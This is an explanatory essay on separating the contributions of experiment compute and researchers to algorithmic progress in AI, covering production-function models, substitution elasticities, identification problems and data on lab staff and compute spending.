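# Separating the contributions of compute and researchers to algorithmic progress in AI

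## How researchers and experiment compute produce better algorithms

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power ("compute"). For example, a developer might find a way to train a more capable model on the same chips. To find better methods, AI companies pay for researchers, who think of changes and write the code, and for compute to test those changes. Both inputs have grown quickly at the leading companies while their algorithms improved, and economists and forecasters would like to know how much of the improvement each input produced. The question has become more pressing as AI systems take over some of the researchers' thinking, because a company can run more copies of an AI researcher much sooner than anyone can build new chip factories.

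*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If this year's methods reach last year's level with half the compute, A has doubled. The paper's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, the training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text had fallen by a factor of 700, so A had grown 700-fold, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

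The word "algorithm" has a broad meaning here. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts a model's architecture, its training procedure, the techniques for getting good data and the "scaffolding" of tools around a finished model, which is nearly everything except hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, suggested in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) that better data may account for most of the measured gains, in which case "algorithm" is a misleading name. A also measures only savings on things that older methods could already do, so it doesn't capture well a change like the one that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, which produced a model that people could usefully talk to.

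### An example: the Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training to improve its predictions. Adam has been the standard optimizer for about a decade, lately in a version called AdamW. Most of a model's numbers are arranged in matrices, which are rectangular grids, and Adam adjusts each entry separately. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced an optimizer that treats each matrix as a whole. It calculates the proposed change to a matrix, then replaces that change with the nearest orthogonal matrix. This stops a few strong directions from dominating the update and lets training take bigger steps. They reported more than 30% better sample efficiency, meaning that a model needs less training text to reach the same result.

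Muon came out of a contest to train a small language model, nanoGPT, as fast as possible. One later improvement to Muon came almost entirely from mathematics. Finding the nearest orthogonal matrix exactly is slow on AI chips, so Muon's inventors approximated it with a polynomial whose coefficients were good enough but not optimal. Robert Gower, David Persson and Noah Amsel then worked out the best polynomial, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). With their method and other changes, the contest record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.23 minutes.

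Researchers need experiments to find out whether a trick that sets a record on a tiny model also works on a large one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), with eleven optimizers, and tuned each optimizer separately. Several earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers doubled the speed of training. Much of that apparent gain came from comparing them with a poorly tuned baseline, since changing one setting in a common AdamW recipe could by itself double the speed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers fell from 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest. Even these figures slightly overstate the gain in A, because Wen and colleagues measured speed by the amount of text consumed, and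 each Muon step takes somewhat more computation.

Larger tests have been more favorable to Muon. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, consistently outperformed AdamW. The gap mattered most when each update used a very large batch of text, which degraded AdamW's performance. Researchers came up with Muon, but it took a great deal of compute to learn roughly how much it helps.

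### Experiment, training and inference compute

All those test runs used experiment compute (K), the computing power that goes into research. Training compute (T) is the computing power used for the final run, which produces the released model. The same chips can do either job. "The cost of training" a model often refers only to the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. At two Chinese companies, they took 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax) over roughly the following year. The rest of the spending went to trial runs at various scales, unreleased models, basic research and generating synthetic training data.

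Inference compute runs trained models. Most discussions of it concern serving customers, but it also runs AI agents that write research code. Spending on these agents buys research labour (L), the thinking and engineering that goes into research, whether people or machines do it. A company that moves chips from test runs to coding agents gives up K to get more L. Some companies have begun to do this on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

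### The law of motion

Most work on the question starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · F(K, L)^λ

The left side is how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. On the right, F(K, L) is research effort, which combines experiment compute and labour into a single quantity, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Some papers, such as Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), write φ for 1 − β.

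The exponents are easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · F(K, L)^λ

If β is positive, ideas get harder to find, meaning that the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as A rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that the field has already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicate text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

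The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much faster progress gets when more people work at the same time. It can be below 1 because two teams may try the same idea in the same month. Doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ = 0.5.

Data on growth rates mainly identify the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, which is called the returns to research. When A grows at a steady rate, the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find (β times the growth rate of A) exactly offsets the speedup from rising research effort (λ times the growth rate of F), so A grows r times as fast as effort. If r is 1, a lab has to double its research effort with every doubling of efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

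### How compute and labour combine

The law of motion leaves open what F looks like, and most of the dispute is about F. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics, the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

F(K, L) = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is a weight between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Its exact meaning is a matter of prices: if wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that wanted the same research effort at the lowest cost would raise its compute per researcher by σ%. At σ = 0 the lab could not adjust at all, because research would need its inputs in fixed proportions, like a recipe. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At σ = 1 the formula above breaks down, and its limit is the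 simpler Cobb–Douglas form:

F(K, L) = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

In either form, doubling both inputs doubles research effort (constant returns to scale). This assumption doesn't make the model less general, because λ already allows for diminishing returns to research effort.

Readers often confuse two unknowns in F. The first is the compute elasticity of research effort, ε_K, which is the percentage by which effort rises if a lab gets 1% more experiment compute and no more labour. The corresponding elasticity for labour is 1 − ε_K. These elasticities measure how much each input matters at the current mix of compute and labour. The second unknown is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which determines how ε_K and 1 − ε_K change when the mix changes. ε_K stays constant, at γ, only in the Cobb–Douglas case.

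Take a lab with ε_K = 0.5, and set its compute, its labour and its research effort all to 1. Now give it 10% more labour. Effort rises by a little under 5% whether σ is 0.5, 1 or 2, so for small changes σ hardly matters. Much larger additions of labour, with compute still at 1, give very different results:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | ε_K with 100 times the labour |
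|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 0.09 |

With σ = 0.5, effort can never exceed 2, however many researchers are added. Once there are many researchers, nearly all the gain from a further 1% of both inputs comes from compute. With σ = 2, the lab can keep increasing effort without more compute, and ε_K shrinks as it adds researchers. Even a perfect measurement of ε_K today would not be enough to work out which row of the table applies. Knowing σ alone is not enough either. At σ = 1, ten times the labour multiplies effort by 5 if ε_K is 0.3, but only by 2 if ε_K is 0.7.

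σ could plausibly be high, because researchers who think more can save compute by choosing better experiments, running them at a smaller scale and stopping hopeless ones early. It could also be low, because machine learning is empirical and researchers eventually have to run the experiment. Muon's history includes examples of both. Researchers found the best polynomial through algebra, but they needed training runs to measure the true size of Muon's advantage, and the runs that used the least compute overstated it. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, depending on how they define the compute input.

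### When research would speed itself up

The value of σ matters most if AI systems become able to do all the research labour while the stock of chips stays fixed. Progress might then keep getting faster on its own. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate of A rises as A rises, with no increase in outside inputs. Automating research does not guarantee it, because new ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress.

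The link from A back to research is that better algorithms make AI labour cheaper. If efficiency doubles, and the gain carries over from training models to running them, the same inference compute runs twice as many AI researchers. A 1% rise in A therefore brings 1% more labour, which raises research effort by (1 − ε_K)% and the growth rate by λ(1 − ε_K)%. Meanwhile harder ideas lower the growth rate by β%. Progress accelerates as long as

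λ(1 − ε_K) > β

and whether it goes on accelerating depends on where ε_K heads as AI labour piles up against a fixed amount of experiment compute. That is the job of σ, and it yields the three conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive.

**If σ is below 1, growth can keep rising only if β is below 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find as A increases.** As labour grows, the compute elasticity rises towards 1, so extra labour ends up adding almost nothing and research effort approaches a ceiling set by the fixed compute. But if β were below 0, a constant team of human researchers would also have produced ever faster progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. A temporary acceleration remains possible, and its length would depend on how far away the ceiling was.

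**If σ equals 1, (1 − ε_K) · λ/β must be above 1.** More labour always helps, with no ceiling on the gains, but fixed compute weakens the feedback by the same proportion at every stage. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts ε_K at about two thirds. That would leave only a third of the returns to research, so r (λ/β) would have to exceed 3.

**If σ is above 1, λ/β must be above 1.** As labour replaces experiments, the compute elasticity falls towards 0, and research effort eventually grows at the same rate as labour. The outcome then depends only on whether the growth in AI researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

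Suppose r is 2, ε_K is two thirds and β is positive. Acceleration would then sustain itself if and only if σ is above 1. Yet everything a lab could measure about its current operations might be the same whether σ is above 1 or not.

All three conditions assume that AI can do every task a researcher does. Tadepalli drops that assumption and finds that the share of research tasks AI can perform must also grow fast enough, or the remaining human tasks will limit the pace of research.

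The condition for σ below 1 also depends on what counts as the fixed input. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the relevant input is experiments rather than compute, and that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute. If a doubling of A doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, neither input falls behind the other, and the condition becomes λ/β above 1 whatever the value of σ. The counterargument is that useful experiments have to be near the size of the largest current models. If developers put each efficiency gain into more capable models, a fixed stock of chips can run no more of those experiments than before. Forethought responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has dropped sharply over the past ten years, while algorithmic progress has not slowed.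 This weakens the strictest version of the counterargument, but it does not show that small experiments are good enough. In the optimizer tests by Wen and colleagues, a 40% advantage at 130 million parameters shrank to 10% at 1.2 billion.

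## Why inputs that grow together cannot be told apart

To use any of these conditions, a forecaster needs values for r, ε_K and σ. Past data are the natural source, since labs have been adding researchers and compute for years while A kept rising. If the law of motion is right, the growth rates of researchers, compute and A give a fairly good estimate of r. But ε_K can hardly be estimated from them, and σ is even harder to estimate.

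### One equation with two unknowns

Write g_A, g_F, g_K and g_L for the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, research effort, experiment compute and labour. When A grows steadily, it grows r times as fast as effort, so g_A = r · g_F. The growth rate of effort is in turn an average of the growth rates of compute and labour, weighted by their elasticities:

g_A = r · [ε_K · g_K + (1 − ε_K) · g_L]

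Cunningham and colleagues derive the same equation with three inputs, because they count human researchers separately from the inference compute that runs AI researchers.

For work on frontier language models since late 2022, Ho and Whitfill put the yearly growth rates at 1.1 for A, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for labour. These are logarithmic rates. A rate of 1.1 means that A multiplied by e^1.1, or about 3, each year, while compute grew about 3.7-fold and labour about 2.3-fold. Once these numbers are in the equation, r and ε_K are still unknown, and every choice of ε_K has an r that fits perfectly:

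| ε_K | Joint return, r | Return to labour alone, (1 − ε_K) · r | Return to compute alone, ε_K · r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

Across the whole range of possible splits, the joint return falls only from 1.29 to 0.85, while the return to labour alone falls from 1.29 to zero. In the Cobb–Douglas case (σ = 1), automated research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if and only if the return to labour alone were above 1. With these growth rates, that requires ε_K to be below about 0.16, and the growth rates provide no evidence about whether it is.

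When compute and researchers grow at similar rates, the data cannot show how the joint return r splits between them, but the estimate of r barely depends on that split. Whatever the weights, r must lie between g_A/g_K and g_A/g_L, and these bounds converge as the inputs' growth rates do. If the growth rates were equal, ε_K would drop out of the equation. This happens in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who assume that efficiency, researchers and experiment compute all triple each year. Leaving aside inference compute, they get r = 1 without needing the weights, on which they had no good data. Their value of r therefore contains no information about what labour could do by itself.

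More years of data help separate the two contributions only if the ratio of g_K to g_L changes. If both inputs grew half as fast for a while, A would eventually grow half as fast too, and the equation for that period would be the old one divided by two.

A small change in the ratio of compute growth to labour growth doesn't help much in telling them apart. Suppose the true ε_K is 0.67, and in a second period compute growth slows from 1.3 to 1.2 while labour growth stays at 0.85. Once growth is steady again, g_A should be 1.036. If someone measures it 3% too high, at 1.066, solving the two equations gives an ε_K of about 0.31. An error much smaller than the usual uncertainty about algorithmic progress has then moved most of the credit from compute to labour.

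### Collinearity

Statisticians call this problem collinearity: explanatory variables move so closely together that nobody can estimate their separate effects precisely. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the logarithm of the law of motion is an ordinary linear regression:

ln g_A = constant − β · ln A + λε_K · ln K + λ(1 − ε_K) · ln L + error

Without the ln A term, the standard error of each input's coefficient is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs, where ρ is the correlation between ln K and ln L. At a correlation of 0.99, that factor is about 7, and offsetting it would take about 50 times as many observations. The correlation affects the precision of the coefficients' sum, λ, far less. If the inputs vary equally, the standard error of the difference between the coefficients is 14 times the standard error of their sum. An analyst could therefore estimate the inputs' combined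 effect fairly well but have little idea how much each contributed.

A correlation of 0.99 is ordinary for quantities that grow this fast. Suppose compute and labour follow the growth rates above. Even if each independently strays from its trend by about 30% in a typical year, their correlation over ten yearly observations is still about 0.99. The trends multiply compute by more than 100,000 and labour by about 2,000 over that period, so the deviations are tiny by comparison.

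All the information about the split is in those wobbles. This becomes obvious when the analyst adds a time trend to the regression, because the trend absorbs the steady growth and leaves only the wobbles. In the ten-year example, adding the trend raises the standard error on compute from about 7 times to about 12 times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. The trend is still worth including. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that research in neighboring fields can raise a field's efficiency without appearing in its measured inputs. If that outside help grows steadily, a regression without a trend will attribute its effects to the lab's own researchers and chips. Measurement error also weakens the evidence. If half of a 30% movement in measured headcount comes from miscounting, a good part of the information used to separate the two inputs is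 noise.

The term ln A, which represents the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, also follows a nearly straight line under steady growth. It equals r · ln F plus a constant, so the slowdown from harder ideas cancels the speedup from rising effort, and the left side of the regression hardly changes. A model in which λ and β are both zero, so that efficiency improves at a constant rate regardless of effort, fits such a history just as well.

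Erdil and colleagues treat this as a practical problem. They propose that any serious measure of research inputs should at least be able to reject λ = 0, and they report that often no measure can. Research effort could still matter, since the law of motion predicts steady progress from rapidly rising effort when ideas get harder to find. But the failure to reject λ = 0 means that the r column of the table depends on assuming the law of motion.

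Leaving out an input removes the collinearity. Erdil and colleagues give experiment compute as an example of an input that a study of software progress might miss. A regression on researchers alone would have small standard errors, but it would attribute all the progress to labour, as in the first row of the table.

### Substitution appears only as curvature

To estimate ε_K, one needs to know how steeply research effort rises with each input. The elasticity of substitution depends on how those slopes change, which is a fainter signal. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, sets out an approximation by the economist Jan Kmenta that makes this plain. Choose units so that K and L both start at 1. Then, for values of σ not too far from 1 and moderate changes in the mix,

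ln F ≈ γ · ln K + (1 − γ) · ln L + ½ · ((σ − 1)/σ) · γ(1 − γ) · (ln K − ln L)²

The first two terms are the Cobb–Douglas function. σ appears only in the last term, multiplied by the square of the log ratio of the inputs. If compute per unit of labour never changed, that term would stay at zero and σ would have no observable effect. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses the same approximation to test for substitution between scientists and compute in computer vision research.

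Because of the square, small changes have very little effect. With equal weights, doubling compute while labour stays fixed multiplies effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, by 1.41 if σ is 1 and by 1.46 if σ is 2. Raising σ fourfold, from strong complements to strong substitutes, therefore increases the resulting effort by about 9%.

Nerlove works out an example from the postwar United States, where the capital stock grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than the labor force between 1947 and 1960. Lowering the elasticity of substitution, σ, from 1 to 0.5 would have changed output growth by about 0.01 percentage points a year. The effect should be easier to detect in AI labs, because their compute has outgrown their labor by 0.45 a year in log terms, 15 times the American gap, and the effect grows with the square of the gap. But even there, with a compute weight of two thirds, the same change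 in σ lowers the first year's growth in research effort by only about 0.02, from about 1.15.

The difference accumulates, so a long enough history might reveal it if nothing else affected progress. However, when both inputs grow at constant rates, the log ratio is a straight line in time and its square is a parabola. Anything else that makes progress curve gently up or down will look the same, such as outside research speeding up or ideas getting harder to find at a changing rate. And since research effort determines the *growth rate* of A, the curve would appear in the growth rate. Detecting it requires good year-by-year data on progress, but Ho and Whitfill had only an average.

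### Substitution or biased technical change?

One could estimate σ from what labs buy instead of measuring research output. If labs use much more compute per researcher after chips get cheaper relative to researchers, that suggests a high σ. But labs might have wanted more compute per researcher even without the price change, because the way they do research had changed.

Economists call technical change *biased* when it raises the productivity of one input more than the other's. In AI research, a good coding tool makes an hour of a researcher's time go further, while a better method for extrapolating from small training runs does the same for a unit of experiment compute. Let b be the yearly growth in the productivity of labour minus the growth in the productivity of compute. For a lab that keeps its costs down, a formula in Nerlove's survey implies:

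growth of K/L = σ · (growth of wages relative to the price of compute) + (1 − σ) · b

The last term changes sign at σ = 1. When researchers become more productive, the lab needs more compute if the inputs are complements, but does better to use more researchers if the inputs are substitutes.

Now suppose that compute per researcher grows by 0.45 a year while relative wages grow by 0.30 (the second number is made up for the example). Both of these fit:

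- σ = 0.5 and b = 0.60, because 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.45
- σ = 2 and b = 0.15, because 2 × 0.30 − 1 × 0.15 = 0.45

In the first case, compute is a bottleneck, and labs buy chips because their researchers have become so productive. In the second, labs could largely do without chips and buy them mostly because they are cheap. An analyst who assumed no bias would get σ = 1.5 and might not notice that this estimate came from the assumption.

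Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved that the problem is general. Their result, as quoted by Stewart and Li in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, is that the observable market history of a single economy with a standard production function could equally have come from another production function with any elasticity or any bias at the observed points. So even a complete and accurate record of prices, inputs and output is not enough to identify the elasticity or the bias.

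All the combinations of compute and labour that would yield a certain amount of research effort this year form a curve. The lab's actual choice is one point on that curve, and if the lab minimizes its costs, relative prices give the slope there. σ describes how the slope changes along the curve, so measuring it takes at least two points. But next year's point lies on next year's curve, and technical change may have altered the curve's shape. Two points from different years therefore don't determine the curvature of either curve unless the analyst already knows how the curve moved.

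Economists get around this problem by assuming something about how technology changes. Nerlove shows that, if the mix of inputs and their shares of spending vary, it is enough to assume that all technical change works through the productivity of the two inputs and that each input's productivity grows at a constant rate. *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018) observes that most work on the elasticity of substitution makes the stronger assumption that technical change is neutral, meaning that it has no bias. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) found, with both algebra and simulations, that getting the form of technical change wrong can substantially bias estimates of this elasticity when an economy is growing at a nearly steady rate.

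Economists studying whole countries have tried this with decades of data, without much success. Nerlove's survey reports two American estimates of σ made by the same method, 0.57 for 1909–49 and 0.37 for 1919–58, and Nerlove could not explain why moving the period by about a decade should matter so much. Stewart and Li had far better data, the Canadian national accounts for 1961 to 2012, and a model that let the productivity of capital and labor grow at different and changing rates. Earlier work with this model on American and European data had been encouraging, but on the Canadian data they found several competing solutions and concluded that neither σ nor the biases were well determined.

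AI labs have a much shorter record, and constant bias is hard to believe for companies whose coding agents improved as abruptly as they did in 2026. Statisticians also observe a country's output directly, but no one observes research effort that way.

### Inputs that respond to progress

The problem described so far makes the inputs hard to separate, but it doesn't make the estimates systematically wrong. In 1944, Jacob Marschak and William Andrews described a problem that does. A firm's managers choose its inputs using knowledge of its prospects that the economist doesn't have. Whatever they know therefore affects both the inputs and the output, which economists call endogeneity.

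Suppose a lab finds a promising new training method. The method alone would raise the growth rate of A by 20%, but the managers are so excited by it that they double both compute and staff. If λ is really 0.5, the doubling raises growth by 41%, so growth rises by about 70% in total. Someone who sees only the inputs and the growth rate would calculate a λ of 0.76. The overestimate may also be split unevenly between compute and staff. If the lab can rent chips within weeks but takes months to hire, compute will rise first and will seem more important than it is.

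A funding round poses a milder version of the problem. If investors put money in for reasons unconnected with research results, the new money would be a fair test of what more resources can do. It would still do little to separate the contributions of compute and researchers, because the lab would spend it on both together. Investors usually care about results, though, so a funding round often has the first problem too.

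Enough observations would overcome collinearity, but more data of the same kind would not fix endogeneity and would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Nerlove mentions agriculture as an exception, where it can be safe to treat inputs as independent of luck because farmers have to plant before they know the weather. AI labs, by contrast, get results all the time and can move chips between projects in response. Whitfill and Wu list endogeneity among the limitations of their estimates, and add that much of the variation in their data comes from firms scaling up their training compute over time.

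### The standard remedies

Economists have worked on this problem for eighty years, mostly with data on hundreds or thousands of factories. Their first remedy is an *instrument*, a variable that changes an input for reasons unrelated to the hidden prospects and affects progress only through that input. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study by Helmers and Overman (2017) of the Diamond Light Source, a synchrotron (a machine that produces intense X-rays) built in the United Kingdom. The synchrotron gave nearby scientists more research capital, and their publications increased relative to those of British scientists elsewhere.

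Separating two inputs requires at least two such shifts, which must change the inputs in different proportions. For AI labs, a six-month delay in opening a data center, caused by a fault in the local power grid, might be a good instrument for compute. But a lab could rent chips elsewhere or take some away from its customers, in which case the delay would hardly affect research. Restrictions on chip exports change compute more, but they may also push researchers towards methods that save compute, which would affect A in a way that doesn't depend only on the amount of compute. Even a perfect instrument would be a single event at one or two labs, and many other things would be changing in the same months.

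Another approach uses *lagged inputs*, taking last year's staff and chips as instruments for this year's, because they can't be a response to this year's surprises. This works only if surprises don't last. A promising line of research may keep producing gains for years, and labs order compute well ahead based on what they expect to find. Lagged inputs also follow the same trends as current ones, so they don't reduce collinearity. A one-year lag would also shrink Whitfill and Wu's dataset from 27 yearly observations to 23, because each of the four labs would lose its first year. DeepSeek has data only for 2023 and 2024, so it would have one observation left, which contributes nothing once the regression allows for permanent differences between labs.

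The most elaborate remedy is the *control function*, which Olley and Pakes introduced in 1996 to infer what managers know about their firm's prospects from how much they invest. If a firm with better prospects always invests more, given its existing capital, then the economist can work out those prospects from investment and capital, and hold them constant. The textbook chapter *Production Functions and Productivity* describes two steps. The first regresses output on labour and a flexible function of investment and capital, which gives the coefficient on labour. The flexible function combines capital's direct effect on output with the effect of the firm's prospects, so a second step is needed to estimate the coefficient on capital. This step uses the way productivity develops over time, and relies on the fact that capital takes time to install, so this year's capital shouldn't depend on this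 year's unexpected changes in productivity.

Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015) found that the first step also suffers from collinearity. If managers also choose labour after looking at their capital and their prospects, then labour depends on capital and investment. Once the regression includes the flexible function of capital and investment, labour has no independent variation left. Their version of the method estimates both the labour and capital coefficients in the second step, and it relies even more on assumptions about which inputs firms choose before they get news about their prospects and which they choose after.

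It's difficult to see how either version could work with only a handful of labs. A cubic function of two variables has ten coefficients, and each lab also needs its own constant, which is a lot to estimate from 27 observations. The method also assumes that prospects are the only hidden influence on investment, but investment at AI companies also depends on the mood of investors, what rivals are building and how many chips NVIDIA can deliver. A jump in spending may mean that researchers have found something, or just that a rival has announced a bigger data center. These methods also require a measure of each lab's own progress, which is hard to isolate because labs learn from one another and from published research.

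### What kind of variation would help

To estimate ε_K, we need to see one input change while the other stays fixed, or see the two change in clearly different proportions, for a reason unrelated to how promising the research was. The change needn't be large. For example, a lab's accidental loss of a tenth of its experiment compute would be informative if we could measure the effect on its progress.

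Comparing models from the same year avoids the shared trends, because the state of the field is roughly the same for all of them. Besiroglu and colleagues do this with computer vision models. Teams with more compute may still have better ideas or better people, so this method deals with the trends more convincingly than with endogeneity.

We can estimate σ only if the ratio of compute to labour changes a lot. If one input doubles, the results under a low and a high σ differ by only a few percent, but if labour grows tenfold, they differ by more than a factor of two. The ratio never changed nearly that much when all researchers were human. AI agents may now be producing such a change, given how quickly OpenAI has been moving research compute to them. Unfortunately, OpenAI moved the compute because the agents had become much more useful, so the shift is both a response to progress and a case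 of biased technical change.

Random assignment would avoid both difficulties. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could give teams randomized amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI labour in place of people to reduce the cost. Chance, rather than a manager's hopes, would then determine what each team received. If the teams worked during the same few weeks, technology would have little time to change, so their different mixes of labour and compute would provide several points on the same curve.

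## Counting researchers and experiment compute

Until labs run experiments like that, estimates of r must rely on counts of people and chips, and outsiders compiled most of these counts. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, errors in a count affect the estimate only if their proportional size changes over time. Both counts have several errors of this kind.

### Staff

The main public record of staff at AI companies is a dataset that Epoch AI compiles from company statements and news reports. Its documentation lists only 51 staff counts across all companies and years. From these and similar data, Cunningham and colleagues infer that staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

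OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 in 2026, according to People Matters' *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. That is a logarithmic growth rate of 0.58, lower than the 0.85 that Ho and Whitfill derived from OpenAI's earlier staff counts. Public numbers for other labs are vaguer. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* noted in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of employees, but still far fewer than Google DeepMind.

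These headcounts are hard to compare across companies. OpenAI's total includes its lawyers and salespeople, whereas Google DeepMind can leave much of that work to the rest of Google. Companies also outsource different work. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found 27 openings at xAI for work on human data, such as labeling examples for training. Other labs mostly pay contractors for this, so their headcounts leave out most of the people who do it.

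Researchers are probably a shrinking share of the staff, which matters more for estimating r. In early March 2026, research roles made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Within a year, sales and related roles had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson point out that openings are a rough guide to hiring, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. But if a company with 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, hires another 1,000 people, 10% of them researchers, its headcount doubles while its research staff grows by a quarter. Using headcount would then overstate the growth of labour about threefold in log terms and make the estimate of r too low.

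Even a count of researchers would depend on who counts as one. OpenAI's published figures on its "researchers" include everyone in its research organization, even people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as the inventor of a successful training method. It exaggerates the growth of research labour if a lab's first hundred researchers were better than its next thousand, and understates it if the lab's success has let it attract better people. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately, but this would only partly solve the problem.

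### Compute

Figures for total compute are more recent. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. It puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI reported in September that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, an NVIDIA chip used as a common unit of compute.

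All of these figures include chips that serve customers and chips that train released models, so none of them measures experiment compute alone. Spending also grows more slowly than the quantity of compute when computation gets cheaper. Chip sales avoid this problem, but they cover the whole world rather than just the leading labs. Cunningham and colleagues based their tripling of experiment compute on an estimate that global AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Using 2.5 in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, with equal weights on compute and researchers, would raise r from 1 to about 1.09.

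To get from total compute to experiments, analysts subtract. They find out what a developer spent on research and development, estimate what its final training runs cost, and treat the remainder as experiments. There are four such estimates:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share used by final runs | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Investor documents shown to journalists |
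| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Stock market filing |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Stock market filing |
| Allen Institute for AI | Development of Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% | Direct measurement |

The OpenAI estimate comes from *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), by Josh You of Epoch AI. The investor documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was "amortized", meaning it was one year's share of a larger expense that OpenAI had spread over several years. Josh You assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If he had assumed three, the final runs' share would have been about 8% instead of 10%. The documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections.

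Josh You then estimated the cost of training each model that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, he used satellite images of the data center and other evidence to estimate that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges imply a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. The 9.6% is therefore very uncertain, but even the high figure for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

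Denain and Wu had firmer totals for the two Chinese companies, from documents the companies filed before going public in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of arithmetic operations each model needed, the speed chips reach in practice, and the rental price of a chip. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's training cost, and they estimated its cost at between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%.

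*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) draws on records of chip use rather than estimates from prices. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, recorded the use of its own chips while it developed Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Experiments, failed runs and other development work took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours. The total excludes 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the institute used to generate synthetic training data. An analyst who has only financial accounts cannot separate synthetic data generation from experiments, so it gets counted as experiments.

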